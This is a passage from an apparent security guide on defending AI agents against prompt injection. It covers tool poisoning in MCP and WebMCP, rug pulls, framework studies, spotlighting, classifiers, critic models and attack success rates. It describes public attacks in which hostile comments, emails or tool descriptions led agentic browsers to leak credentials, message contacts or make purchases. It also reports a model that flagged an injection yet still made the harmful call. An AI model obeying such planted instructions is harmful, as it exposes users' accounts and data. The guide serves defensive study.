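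Chrome 145 split the permission into one for the local network and one for loopback. According to QZ, a company whose desktop program accepts connections from websites, the loopback prompt reads "Access other apps and services on this device". As this wording suggests, the permission covers loopback addresses in general, so a user who lets a site reach its own helper program also lets it reach an MCP server on another port. Users will also see the prompt on honest sites. In the discussion of the WebSocket change, Hubert Chao of the Chrome team put local connections at roughly 0.1% in Chrome's usage figures and noted that some sites use them to detect fraud.

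A frame from another origin, such as an advertisement, cannot use the permission unless the surrounding page passes it on. If the page does, the user's decision applies to the surrounding site, and the user may not recognize the frame's own address.

### What the permission leaves open

Chrome doesn't require the permission when a whole tab navigates to a local address, such as a router's settings page. A local server should therefore never carry out an action just because a browser loads one of its addresses. Chrome also exempts pages opened from the user's disk, treating them like pages from localhost. It doesn't require the permission when a page from one loopback server sends a request to another, so a compromised web app on the user's machine can contact a tool server without a prompt. On Android, apps that display web pages through the WebView component grant the permission automatically.

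Companies can use Google's administrator policies to loosen the rule for all their staff. They can allow local access for every site, or mark all addresses as public, which has the same effect as turning the restrictions off. Google planned to remove another policy, a temporary opt-out, in Chrome 152. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-87557* (2026) describes a missing check in the permission, which Google fixed in Chrome 153. The flaw was of medium severity because an attacker first had to take over the browser process that displays pages.

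Edge follows Chrome's behaviour, but other browsers differ. In February 2026, Luz reported that Firefox had a similar permission that covered WebSockets but was on by default only for users with strict tracking protection. Safari had no such prompt, although it blocked unencrypted WebSocket connections from secure pages, even to loopback. In July, developers of Safari's engine were working on a comparable check (Gower, 2026, *Add the Local Network Access check algorithm and a NetworkProcess-resident permission stub*). A browser built into a coding tool may also behave differently, and a hostile extension can have wider permissions than any page. A tool's developer can't choose the user's browser, so the server still needs its own checks.

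### Checking a product from its documentation and settings

An assessor can find most of these weaknesses without attacking anything:

1. Find out how the host application connects to each local tool. For a stdio server, also check whether any program with an open port can start it.
2. For each server on a port, confirm that it listens only on the loopback address. A server that listens on all addresses is open to other machines as well.
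3. Compare the installed versions with the fixed versions in the table of public cases. For a server built with an MCP kit, look up the kit's version in its list of dependencies.
4. Look for the lists of permitted origins and hosts. A wildcard that accepts any site defeats the check.
5. Confirm that the server requires a random token by default, and from every type of client.
6. Search the documentation for exceptions for "local", "trusted" or "loopback" connections. An exception to authentication, pairing or rate limits repeats the mistake behind ClawJacked.
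7. In Chrome, check that the version is 147 or later, review which sites have permission to reach local apps, and look for company policies that grant it to all sites.

If one of these protections is undocumented, the assessor should count it as missing until the developer or a test confirms that it exists.

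## Checking the tools that servers and web pages offer

A random token and a strict Origin check let a tool server refuse unauthorized requests, but they don't protect the agent from the server itself, because the server's developer writes the tool descriptions that the model reads. Tools offered by web pages pose the same problem.

### How a description does harm without a call

The model reads every available tool's description before it chooses one. In *tool poisoning*, a form of indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing hostile instructions in a tool's name, description or input schema. The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated the attack against Claude Desktop and Cursor in April 2025.

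A poisoned tool can affect an agent that never calls it, as *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents* (Song, Dai and Tao, 2026) points out. Suppose the employee with the expense agent adds a currency converter from a developer she doesn't know. All her receipts are in her own currency, so the agent never calls the converter. The model still reads the converter's description, and an instruction there could affect how it uses the form filler, which she trusts. She would never see a permission prompt for the converter, so disconnecting it is safer than leaving it connected and unused.

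A tool description may also influence the model more than a web page would. According to Song and colleagues, host applications typically load descriptions as privileged context, so defences that teach a model to distrust retrieved text often work poorly on these descriptions.

Huang and colleagues tested seven host applications and found that five did not examine tool definitions before passing them to the model. Claude Desktop and Cline showed the inputs of each tool call for approval, but users had to scroll sideways to see long values. In one demonstration, the part out of view contained stolen credentials.

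### Four problems that need different checks

Hidden instructions are only one way a tool can go wrong, and a check that finds them may miss the others.

| Problem | Who can cause it | What can reveal it | What that check misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in a tool's definition | The server's maker, the page's owner or a script on the page | Reading or scanning the definition before the model does | Instructions that look like ordinary documentation |
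| A tool that does something other than it describes | The same people, or a careless developer | Reviewing the code and watching what the tool does | Code on someone else's server |
| A tool that changes after approval | The server's maker, or someone who takes over the server | Comparing the definition with a stored copy | New behaviour behind an unchanged definition |
| Hostile text in a trusted tool's output | Anyone whose words the tool returns | Marking and filtering each result | Text that the filter doesn't recognise |

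A description can mislead without being malicious. Huang gives the example of a shop's tool called `finalizeCart`, which might display the cart or complete the purchase. If the user only wanted to see the cart and the agent guesses wrong, the mistake costs money, and the shop and the agent's maker can each blame the other.

Security researchers call a harmful change to a tool after approval a *rug pull*. According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, the protocol has no built-in way for a client to verify that a tool is the one its user approved. For example, an attacker who compromises a server could replace the description of a file reader that a security team had already audited. Some servers also load code while running, so their behaviour can change without a new version of the package.

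A legitimate tool, such as a mail reader, can return hostile output, and reviewing the tool's definition cannot show what future messages will contain.

### Page tools that change during a session

The tools a web page offers can change while an agent is working. In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied how a compromised third-party script, such as an advertising component loaded by a legitimate site, could exploit this. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks: saving an article to a knowledge base, emailing a sales report, completing a shop checkout and updating a graphics driver. Each task required using three legitimate tools in a fixed order.

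The attacks either replaced a legitimate tool or added a malicious one with misleading metadata. Any call to the malicious tool immediately sent task data to the researchers' collection point, so each rate below covers both malicious calls and data leakage.

| What the script did | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced a tool during the session | 100% | 100% | 82% | 94% | 18% |
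| Registered a tool's name before the site did | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 17% |
| Added a tool with a misleading description | 78% | 38% | 62% | 59% | 81% |
| Put the misleading text in a very long description | 35% | 0% | 72% | 36% | 85% |
| Combined several of these methods | 78% | 35% | 70% | 61% | 85% |

The replacement attacks leaked the most data, but they usually broke the task, which might alert the user. Lee and colleagues attribute the broken tasks to their test tools, which did not imitate the original tools' replies. A real attacker might therefore leave fewer signs. Misleading descriptions leaked data less often, but the user still received a finished report or order in more than 80% of runs.

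Newer models did better only against misleading descriptions. Two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, called the malicious tool in 74% of runs with a misleading description, compared with 59% for the three newer models. Replacing the tool worked in nearly every run for both generations, which makes sense because the model receives one tool under the expected name and no information showing that another script registered it.

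The 94% figure for replacement during a session is less reliable than it looks. In a separate timing test, replacement always worked before the agent started but never at three later points, two of which were still before the first tool call. The success rate of misleading descriptions fell gradually, from 82% before any sensitive data entered the session to 28% just before the final action. The researchers also used a software imitation of WebMCP instead of Chrome's own version, and ran the agent outside a full browser.

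### Who owns a page tool

Lee and colleagues propose four changes to WebMCP:

- Each tool should have a permanent identifier tied to its origin, its page and the script that registered it.
- If a tool changes or disappears, the agent should recheck any plan that relied on it.
- Tools should declare what data they need and where they send it, and third-party tools should get no sensitive data by default.
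- The browser should log every registration, change and call, and ask the user before high-risk actions.

A simple version of the identity proposal rejected a second tool with the same name from a different origin, and a simple version of the data-flow proposal restricted the inputs that third-party tools could receive. Leakage fell to 0% in all five conditions, with task completion close to normal. The agent still called the targeted tool in most attempts, so limiting what a tool receives can prevent leaks even if the model is fooled.

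The identity check would be harder to build in a real browser than in the test, where the researchers simulated the origins. A script that a page loads from an advertising network runs with the page's own origin, so comparing origins can't separate it from the site's code. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in their follow-up paper, *WebMCP-Phalanx*, that the browser cannot distinguish scripts within one origin.

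The follow-up instead has the browser give an unforgeable credential to the script that registers a tool, and require that credential to remove or replace the tool. This cut the success rate of both attacks from 100% to 0%. But a malicious script can still register a name first and receive a valid credential. An April 2026 copy of the WebMCP draft specification has a similar gap, because the browser rejects a duplicate name and so protects whichever script registered it first. That copy's security section contained only a heading.

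### How much protection frameworks add

Developers often build agents with a *framework*, a code library that connects the model to its tools. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested whether frameworks stop poisoned tools from reaching or misleading the model. They ran 18 models through 11 frameworks and a direct connection to OpenAI's interface, with 45 attack scenarios, making 9,720 combinations in all.

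Each agent had access to an honest server with file and web tools, a malicious server, and a folder containing a planted secret. A separate logging server recorded any request sent to the attacker's address. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the agent issued a harmful tool call or the logging server received a request.

Attacks succeeded in 2,113 of the 9,215 combinations that gave a result, or 22.9%. In 255 of them, about 2.8% of the total, the logging server received the secret itself. The true rate of possible theft lies between these figures, because many harmful calls went to dummy tools on the malicious server that never sent anything over the network. MCPTox, an earlier benchmark, reported success rates as high as 72.8% for individual models, but it counted the calls a model produced and did not check that they ran.

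The choice of model made the largest difference. Claude Fable 5 failed in 0.4% of its tests, Claude Opus 4.8 in 1.5%, GPT-5.5 in 12.4% and Amazon Nova Pro in 49.7%. Newer models were not always safer. Mistral Large 3 failed about twice as often as Mistral Large 2. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the prompt injection in its output but still made the harmful call.

Nine of the twelve configurations had overall rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and a review of their code found no deliberate check of tool descriptions in any of the twelve. The exceptions had other causes:

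- Pydantic AI had a rate of 16.6% because it refuses two tools with the same name, which blocked scenarios that reused a legitimate name.
- AG2 had a rate of 4.6% because the component that runs its tools rarely completed the outgoing call. The model still requested the call, so this is weak evidence that AG2 is secure.
- smolagents had a rate of 34.4%, which the researchers link to its practice of presenting tools to the model as program code.

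The averages don't show all of the frameworks' influence. For Llama 4 Maverick, the rate varied by 36.5 percentage points across the nine similar configurations. Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of host application matters more than the choice of model, but their experiment could not measure how much the model matters because six of their seven applications used Claude Sonnet 4.5. An assessor should test the exact combination of model and host application that a company plans to use.

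Shaikh and Montaruli also tested a simple scanner that flags instruction-like phrases, encoded text and descriptions longer than 500 characters. The scanner uses little enough computing power to run on every tool, but it rejected only 20 of the 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of those nine referred to another tool on the same server, as good documentation often does.

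The researchers reported their findings to four organisations in five reports, all of which were rejected. The maintainers of the MCP software kit said that host applications should review tool calls. LangChain's maintainers replied that their library is supposed to pass on descriptions unchanged. Microsoft and deepset, the company behind Haystack, treat a connected server as trusted, although deepset agreed to make this clearer in its documentation. Because none of the four accepted responsibility for a fix, a company that builds on these frameworks has to add its own checks.

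The study measured only data theft, so it gives no rate for deleted files or unwanted purchases. Each test began with a single user request, and the attacks used published techniques that may have been in some models' training data. Its low rate of 3.8% for tools added during a session does not contradict Lee and colleagues, because the descriptions in those scenarios mentioned such a change but no tool was actually added.

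### Comparing a description with the code

A scanner has only the tool's description to check, so it can't confirm which instructions belong there. Song and colleagues use the tool's code as a reference. A language model summarises what the code does without relying on the description, then compares the two and flags any instruction or behaviour in the description that the code doesn't support. For example, it would flag an instruction about the user's mailbox in a currency converter's description, because nothing in the code would correspond to it.

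The test used 503 tools, 377 with poisoned descriptions and 126 harmless. Qwen3-14B, the best of five small open models, classified 93.8% of them correctly. The paper reports that it missed 3.5% of the poisoned tools, but the error analysis lists 16 misses, which would be 4.2%. It also wrongly flagged 12.7% of the harmless tools. Accuracy depended heavily on the model, and Vicuna-7B classified only 23.1% correctly.

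Flagging every tool in this test set would have scored 75%, so the comparison's 93.8% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. It still did much better than checks of the description alone. PromptArmor, a detector that uses a language model, missed 60.7% of the poisoned tools. Another language-model detector caught them all but also flagged 91.3% of the harmless ones.

Poisoned tools are much rarer in practice than in the test set. One survey of 1,899 open-source MCP servers, cited by Huang and colleagues, found signs of tool poisoning in 5.5%. If a company checked 1,000 tools and 50 were poisoned, the method would, at the reported rates, catch about 48 of them and wrongly flag about 121 harmless tools, so roughly seven in ten warnings would be false. Simplified code in the test set may explain some of the false alarms, since 14 of the 15 that the researchers examined involved such code,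 which did less than its description promised.

Song and colleagues assumed that the code was harmless and altered only the descriptions, so they did not test whether the method can find tools with harmful code. A malicious developer could confuse the checker with misleading comments in the code, and a harmful tool with an accurate description would pass. The checker also needs the source code, which remote servers usually don't provide.

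### What WebMCP's hints tell an agent

A web page can attach labels, called annotations, to its tools. `readOnlyHint` indicates that a tool reads data without changing anything. `untrustedContentHint` indicates that a tool's output may include text from users or other outside sources. In its September 2026 guidance, Chrome for Developers adds `consequentialHint` for significant actions, such as booking travel or transferring money, so the agent or browser can ask the user first.

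Under the WebMCP draft, a site writes its own tools and sets the `readOnlyHint` value for each one. The browser records that value without checking it against the tool's code, so a tool labeled read-only could delete the user's saved addresses. Even an accurate label only rules out changes, so a read-only search tool can still send the site everything the agent types into it.

MCP has similar annotations and the same weakness. Clients must treat the annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If a tool has no annotations, clients should assume that it can make destructive changes and contact outside systems. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use information that it couldn't trust.

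Whether an agent should trust a hint depends on whether the hint makes it more or less careful. An agent takes little risk by believing a site that labels its output as untrusted or its action as consequential. Believing `readOnlyHint` is riskier, because the agent may then skip a confirmation. A missing `untrustedContentHint` doesn't show that the output is trustworthy, since the developer may have forgotten the hint or left it out on purpose.

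Chrome for Developers recommends that agent builders assume a tool changes state unless its description or `readOnlyHint` clearly indicates otherwise. This is too lenient, because a dishonest site could use either one to avoid a confirmation. It would be safer to accept `readOnlyHint` only from sites that the user or the company has already decided to trust.

The hint may also make a model more willing to call a tool. In Lee and colleagues' tests, a malicious tool whose only deliberate lure was `readOnlyHint` succeeded in 87% of runs in one test and 6% in another. The higher figure probably overstates the hint's effect, because the malicious tool also had a plausible office-related name, which differed from that of the harmless-looking comparison tool.

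### What host applications can do

A host application can let the user approve tools individually instead of accepting everything a server offers. The approval screen should show the full description and every input, without sideways scrolling. The application should also keep unapproved tools out of the model's input, because a tool's description could influence the model even if the model couldn't call the tool.

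The application can detect later changes by storing a *hash* of each approved definition, a short value computed from the text that in practice changes with any edit. It recomputes the hash whenever it loads the tool list, and if the values differ, it blocks the tool and shows the user what changed. Shaikh and Montaruli found that none of the frameworks they tested made this comparison. All of them requested the list at most once per session, so the application has to keep its hashes between sessions.

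A matching hash shows only that the tool's definition has not changed. The user of a local server can also install a specific version of the package and turn off automatic updates so that someone can review each update first, though this also delays security fixes. The operator of a remote server can change its code without any visible sign. *MCP-38* recommends that operators sign their tool definitions and that clients keep a permanent log of changes. A signature helps if an outsider alters the definition, but not if the operator is dishonest.

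Approving page tools one by one is less practical. By August 2026, pages in Chrome's trial had registered tools by script about 172 million times, according to a comment recorded by W3C TAG. That figure includes repeated registrations, but it shows why users can't review every tool by hand. Legitimate sites also change their tools as the user moves between pages, so if every change triggered a warning, users would soon ignore the warnings.

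An agentic browser can instead check, just before each call, that the tool's definition and owner have not changed since the model chose it. It can also hold back all calls until it has inspected every tool on the page, as Lee and colleagues recommend in their August paper. They found that a model sometimes called a malicious tool because of its name alone, before the inspection had finished.

In Lee and colleagues' August design, the browser also monitors what a tool does. If a tool marked read-only makes an unexpected network request, the browser lowers the tool's trust rating and informs the agent, though this may happen only after data has left. The browser would also have to consider where the request went, because a legitimate order-status tool may need to contact the shop's own server.

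### What site owners can do

By default, WebMCP offers a page's tools to agents but not to other websites or to frames from other origins. A developer can add specific origins with the `exposedTo` option. Chrome for Developers advises site owners to share a read-only tool only with sites they would give the same data to directly, since even a list of favourite products reveals something about the user. A tool that can post or buy requires more trust, because the other site could use it to act on the user's behalf.

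Owners can also limit what their tools accept. Google's order-status example accepts only five fixed periods, which gives an agent much less room to include private information by mistake than a free-text field would. The site still has to check every input in its own code, especially if it passes the text to its own AI system. Huang warns that an attacker could use a tool's inputs to inject instructions into that system. Chrome recommends at most 500 characters for a tool description and 1,500 for each output.

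For an online shop, the labels might look like this:

| Tool | `readOnlyHint` | `untrustedContentHint` | `consequentialHint` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check an order's status | Yes | No | No |
| Read customer reviews | Yes | Yes | No |
| Place an order | No | No | Yes |

The review tool needs both of its labels because it changes nothing and returns text that customers wrote. If the shop later adds delivery notes from outside sellers to its order-status results, the order-status tool will need `untrustedContentHint` too.

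These settings don't protect a shop from scripts that it loads into its own pages. `exposedTo` restricts only other origins, and an advertising script in the main page runs with the shop's origin. Until browsers can tell such scripts from the shop's own, the owner should keep third-party scripts off pages whose tools can spend money or reveal account details.

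## Making the model less likely to obey hostile text

Some hostile text will reach the model, and the outcome then depends partly on how the model responds. A shop that keeps outside scripts off its pages still has to show customer reviews, and an agent that reads them takes in whatever the customers wrote. Similarly, the employee with the expense agent can check her tools, but she can't check every email before the agent opens it.

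Developers try to make the model less likely to obey hostile text by training it to give some text less authority, marking untrusted text, scanning that text for attacks, and having a second model review planned actions. All four are *probabilistic guardrails*, defences that depend on a model's judgement and so fail some of the time. A *deterministic guardrail* is a limit that ordinary code enforces whatever the model outputs, such as the lack of a delete function in a folder tool.

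A system instruction is a probabilistic measure, because it is just more text that the model takes into account. Google's (2026) guidance for people who build agents that use WebMCP nevertheless lists a system instruction about tools that carry `untrustedContentHint` among its deterministic measures.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

Training can teach a model to give instructions different authority depending on their source. The host application's standing instructions usually rank first, the user's request second and anything in a tool's result last. Trainers create examples in which these sources conflict. An employee might ask the agent to file her July receipts, one of which contains an instruction to do something else. The trainers reward the model for filing the receipts and ignoring the instruction.

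Google trains Gemini on known attacks so that it learns to resist them, according to Parker. Google says training on adversarial data significantly improved Gemini 2.5. Anthropic says in its safety report on Claude Opus 5 that resistance to prompt injection improved more over Opus 4.8 than any other area of agent safety, with gains across coding, browsing and general computer use.

The model learns from examples, so an attack unlike any of them may still work. Training can also make the model ignore instructions the user wants it to follow, such as the steps of a recipe. The examples therefore have to include harmless instructions too, and the model may misjudge which kind it is reading. Even recognising an attack isn't always enough to stop it, as Shaikh and Montaruli's tests with Claude Sonnet 5 showed.

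Ranking seems to work much better against attacks typed into the chat than against text that arrives through tools. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol, which show 99.99% robustness to direct attacks and 97.13% to indirect ones. The failure rate for indirect attacks is therefore nearly 300 times as high (2.87% versus 0.01%). TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier model. One likely reason is that an agent can refuse a suspicious request in the chat but has to use what its tools return. The indirect figure is the relevant one for an agent that reads web pages.

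### Marking untrusted text

*Spotlighting* marks untrusted text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions. The host application alters the text before passing it to the model, and a standing instruction explains the mark and tells the model to treat marked text as data. Google uses spotlighting in Chrome's agent. Microsoft combines it with a set of detectors called Prompt Shields, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

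Google's guidance for WebMCP compares two methods. *Delimiting* puts a tag before and after the untrusted text. It adds few tokens and keeps the text readable for developers who are debugging, but Google considers it appropriate only for low risks. If an attacker guesses the closing tag and includes it in a page, the rest of the page appears to be outside the marked section. Even without an attacker, the model can mistake other text for the closing tag.

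The second method, *Base64*, is a standard encoding that rewrites any data using 64 plain characters. The host application encodes the whole page or tool result, so nothing in it can look like a closing tag. Google recommends this method when the risk is high. Base64 turns every three bytes into four characters, which makes the text a third longer. Google estimates that the number of tokens also rises by about 33%, but the real increase is probably larger, because models typically represent common words as single tokens and have to split Base64 into short fragments.

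Encoding protects the boundary around the untrusted text, but it doesn't make the text less persuasive. The model has to decode a review to use it, and a hostile sentence is then as readable as it was on the page. Only the standing instruction and the model's training then discourage the model from obeying that sentence. Some models also decode long passages inaccurately, so a developer who chooses Base64 should check that the agent still does its ordinary work well.

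The guidance is inconsistent about which text to mark. It recommends spotlighting for results that carry `untrustedContentHint`, but its sample instruction treats everything WebMCP returns as untrusted. The sample's approach is better because a site may leave out the hint. Screenshots are harder to mark because a host application can label a whole image as untrusted but can't tag or separately encode a sentence inside it.

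Google also advises developers to set a maximum length for tool results and reject anything longer. Ordinary code can enforce this limit by counting tokens, so it is deterministic, unlike spotlighting. The limit leaves less room for an elaborate attack and prevents a very long result from crowding out the user's request, but a short attack can still pass it.

### Scanning pages and tool results

A *classifier* is a model trained to sort text into categories, in this case hostile and harmless. Google recommends running one on the page and its tool descriptions before any tool runs, and again on each tool result. If the classifier detects an injection in a result, the host application should return an error instead of that result, so the hostile text never reaches the agent.

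Chrome's own agent runs a classifier on every page it sees, at the same time as the planning model, which avoids delaying the user. The planner may read a hostile page before the classifier flags it, so Chrome blocks the resulting actions. This should prevent harm as long as no action runs before the classifier finishes.

Parker acknowledges that the classifier can't flag every attack. Like the agent, it has to judge from the text whether a sentence is an attack, and it may know less about what the user wanted. A supplier's email asking the reader to use a new bank account could be an honest notice or a fraud, and the wording may be identical in both cases.

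A stricter classifier setting catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless pages. Even a small error rate adds up over a long task. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages and an agent reads 50 of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%, assuming the errors are independent. Users or developers who are interrupted that often will be tempted to loosen the setting.

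### A second model that doesn't read the page

A *critic* is a separate model that reviews each action the agent plans. Google's version in Chrome is the User Alignment Critic, which Parker introduced in December 2025. The planning model reads the page and proposes an action. The critic receives a description of that action, but not the unfiltered page, and decides whether the action serves the user's stated goal. If the critic approves, the browser carries out the action. Otherwise, the critic returns feedback so the planning model can try another plan, and after repeated failures the planning model can hand control back to the user.

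The critic has less information than the planner, but its task is easier and it doesn't read the text that may have misled the planner. Suppose a fake receipt persuades the expense agent to change the employee's bank details on the expense site. The critic compares this change with her request to file her July receipts, and the mismatch is a good reason to veto it.

The same isolation makes other attacks harder to catch. If the fake receipt leads the planner to enter 480 euros for a 48-euro meal, the critic sees an amount going into the amount field of an expense claim, which is what the user asked for. It hasn't read the receipt, so it can't check the figure. A critic is much better at spotting the wrong kind of action than a wrong detail in the right kind of action.

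Parker says the design prevents web content from poisoning the critic directly. An indirect route may remain, because the planner proposes the action after reading the page and might copy some of the page's words into it. The problem is clearer with page tools, because in Google's WebMCP guidance the critic compares the user's request with the name and inputs of the tool call, and the website's developer chose that name. A host application could reduce this exposure by giving the critic fixed categories, such as "submits a form" or "sends a message", instead of the site's words, but the critic would then have even less information to judge by.

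Google built both the critic and the planner with Gemini, so they may misinterpret a user's request in the same way. Parker's account gives no figures for how many attacks the critic stops or how many legitimate actions it blocks.

### Public demonstrations against real products

In July 2025, the browser company Brave found a flaw in Comet, Perplexity's agentic browser. By posting a comment on a Reddit page, an attacker could take over the Perplexity account of a Comet user who asked for a summary of that page. Chaikin and Sahib explain in *Agentic Browser Security* that Comet passed page text to its model without distinguishing it from the user's request. Perplexity released a first fix within two days, but Brave found it incomplete a day later. Another test on 13 August suggested that the fix had worked. After publishing the details on 20 August, Brave discovered that Comet was still partly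 vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

Brave was developing a rival agent, so it had a commercial interest in the result. The case is also old by the standards of these products. Still, the failed repairs show how hard it is to block a whole class of attacks when attackers can rephrase their instructions.

In a broader demonstration in June 2026, the security company LayerX tested six agentic browsers and browser extensions with BioShocking, an attack that the owner of a malicious web page could carry out. According to *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026), all six copied a user's login credentials from a harmless test file and sent them to the attacker, and none flagged this as a violation of its rules.

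| Product | Vendor's response, according to LayerX |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | OpenAI fixed the problem |
| Claude's browser extension | Anthropic attempted a fix, which failed |
| Comet | Perplexity closed the report without acting |
| Fellou, Genspark and Sigma | No response |

LayerX recommended that these products ask the user before an agent reads from a logged-in account and let users limit what an agent can access. Both measures would help even if the model had been deceived.

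SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* describes PleaseFix, a set of attacks on ChatGPT Atlas and Claude in Chrome. Zenity, which sells security for AI systems, published the attacks in August 2026. By posting a comment on X, an attacker could make Atlas send phishing messages to all of a user's WhatsApp contacts, or order goods from Amazon to the attacker's address despite a restriction on completing purchases. By sending an email, an attacker could make Claude leak the contents of the user's inbox, share every file in the user's Google Drive, and help the attacker take over Slack and X accounts. In each case the user had made only a routine request, such as asking for a summary of recent emails.

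Zenity reported the Atlas attacks to OpenAI in January 2026, and OpenAI acknowledged the report. Zenity reported the Claude attacks to Anthropic in December 2025 and January 2026, and Anthropic classified them as "informative", a label companies usually give to reports they don't plan to treat as a specific flaw. SecurityWeek described the findings as unpatched. Zenity argues that OpenAI has no easy patch because the attacks use Atlas's ability to read a page and act on other signed-in sites, which is what people want from an agentic browser.

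Demonstrations like these show that an attack can work, but not how often it does. The researchers chose the scenarios and published the ones that succeeded. Zenity's reports also predate Claude Opus 5, so they are weak evidence about how newer models would respond to the same text.

### What an attack success rate counts

An *attack success rate* is the share of attack attempts in a test that reach the attacker's goal. The choice of attacks can easily make this rate misleadingly low. If developers train a model on a list of known attacks and then test it on the same list, they learn little about how it handles new attacks.

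An *adaptive attack* is a harder test, because the attacker studies the defence and changes the attack until something works. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) explains how Google DeepMind tests Gemini against such attacks. OpenAI trained a model to act as the attacker. The model tries an attack in simulation and refines it based on how the agent would respond. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that this attacker found strategies OpenAI's human testers had missed, and could steer an agent through harmful tasks lasting hundreds of steps.

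People outside the companies also take part. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) drew on a large public competition in indirect prompt injection. Their co-authors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the American and British governments' AI institutes. Gray Swan, the security company behind the competition, also maintains a standard test that Anthropic uses to compare models.

Published rates differ in the setting, the attacker and the number of attempts:

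| Model | Setting | Attempts | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Browser extension, adaptive attacker | 100 per environment | About 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
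| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | Not comparable | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% |

Anthropic ran the Opus 4.5 test with an attacker that tried and combined many techniques already known to work. In August 2025, it had reported an attack success rate of 11.2% for an early version of the extension with safeguards. PYMNTS describes the later 1% rate as still a meaningful risk. In the Opus 4.6 figures, which VentureBeat took from Anthropic's February 2026 safety report, the model resisted every attempt in one environment but gave way in most cases in another.

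Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency, reports the Fable 5 result and gives 2.09% for Opus 4.8 on the same test. An assessor needs to know whether such a percentage counts scenarios or individual attempts. If at least one of the 200 attempts worked in only 0.41% of scenarios, the model is very hard to attack. If 0.41% of individual attempts worked, an attacker with 200 independent tries would have about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once.

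Opus 5's zero is the best browser result in the table. The Decoder reports it along with Gray Swan scores of 2.0% for Opus 5, 2.8% for Fable 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. But 129 scenarios are too few to establish that the true rate is zero, and real attackers also look for scenarios that the testers left out. Even if the 129 were a random sample of possible scenarios, a true rate as high as 2.3% would still produce no successful attacks about one time in twenty.

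These models are no longer the newest. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) date from November, after the GPT-6 Sol figures and every result in the table. A new release may be less resistant than its predecessor, as Mistral Large 3 was, so the older figures can't replace tests of the new models. PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark with a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon, which belongs to Google's latest generation. The benchmark uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and checks for outcomes such as data theft and ransomware. PromptArmor is promoting its own test, but even one successful attack means Gemini 4 Carbon isn't immune.

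### What happens when an attacker tries again

An attacker can often send another email or post another comment with almost no effort. If each attempt independently has a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 1% success rate per attempt, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

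| Independent attempts | At a 1% rate | At a 0.1% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.99% | 63% |

Cutting an attack's success rate to a tenth means the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. This helps if each attempt costs money or risks detection, but much less if a program can produce the attempts automatically.

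The Opus 4.6 results show that real attempts are not independent. At 17.8% per attempt, the formula predicts near-certain success long before the 200th attempt, but the measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%. This is probably because some targets were much harder than others, and some resisted every attempt.

Suppose a test has 100 scenarios. In 20 of them each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and in the other 80 no attempt ever works. The average rate is 1%, as in the example above. After 100 attempts on each scenario, the attacker will almost certainly have succeeded in the 20 weak ones and nowhere else, so the overall rate is about 20% instead of 63%. If each scenario's chance stays fixed across attempts and the average is the same, differences between scenarios always make the overall rate lower than the formula predicts.

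An adaptive attacker uses each failure to improve the next attempt, so the chance of success can rise as the attack continues. Because users of the same product share the same weaknesses, an attacker can also practise on their own copy, where the victim sees nothing and nobody limits the number of attempts, and then use what worked on many people at once. For those people, the attack's success rate on the first real attempt may be far higher than the vendor's average.

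The formula is therefore a useful warning about small percentages, but it can't predict how often a particular product will fail. A vendor's results are more informative if they show how the attack success rate rises with the number of attempts, as Anthropic's did for Opus 4.6.

### Whether a low rate is good enough

In December 2025, after researchers had demonstrated attacks on Atlas, OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering and said it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". But OpenAI was optimistic that it could keep reducing the real-world risk by finding attacks with its own automated attacker, training the model to resist them and responding quickly to new ones. Google similarly describes Gemini's defences as aiming to make attacks harder, more expensive and easier to detect.

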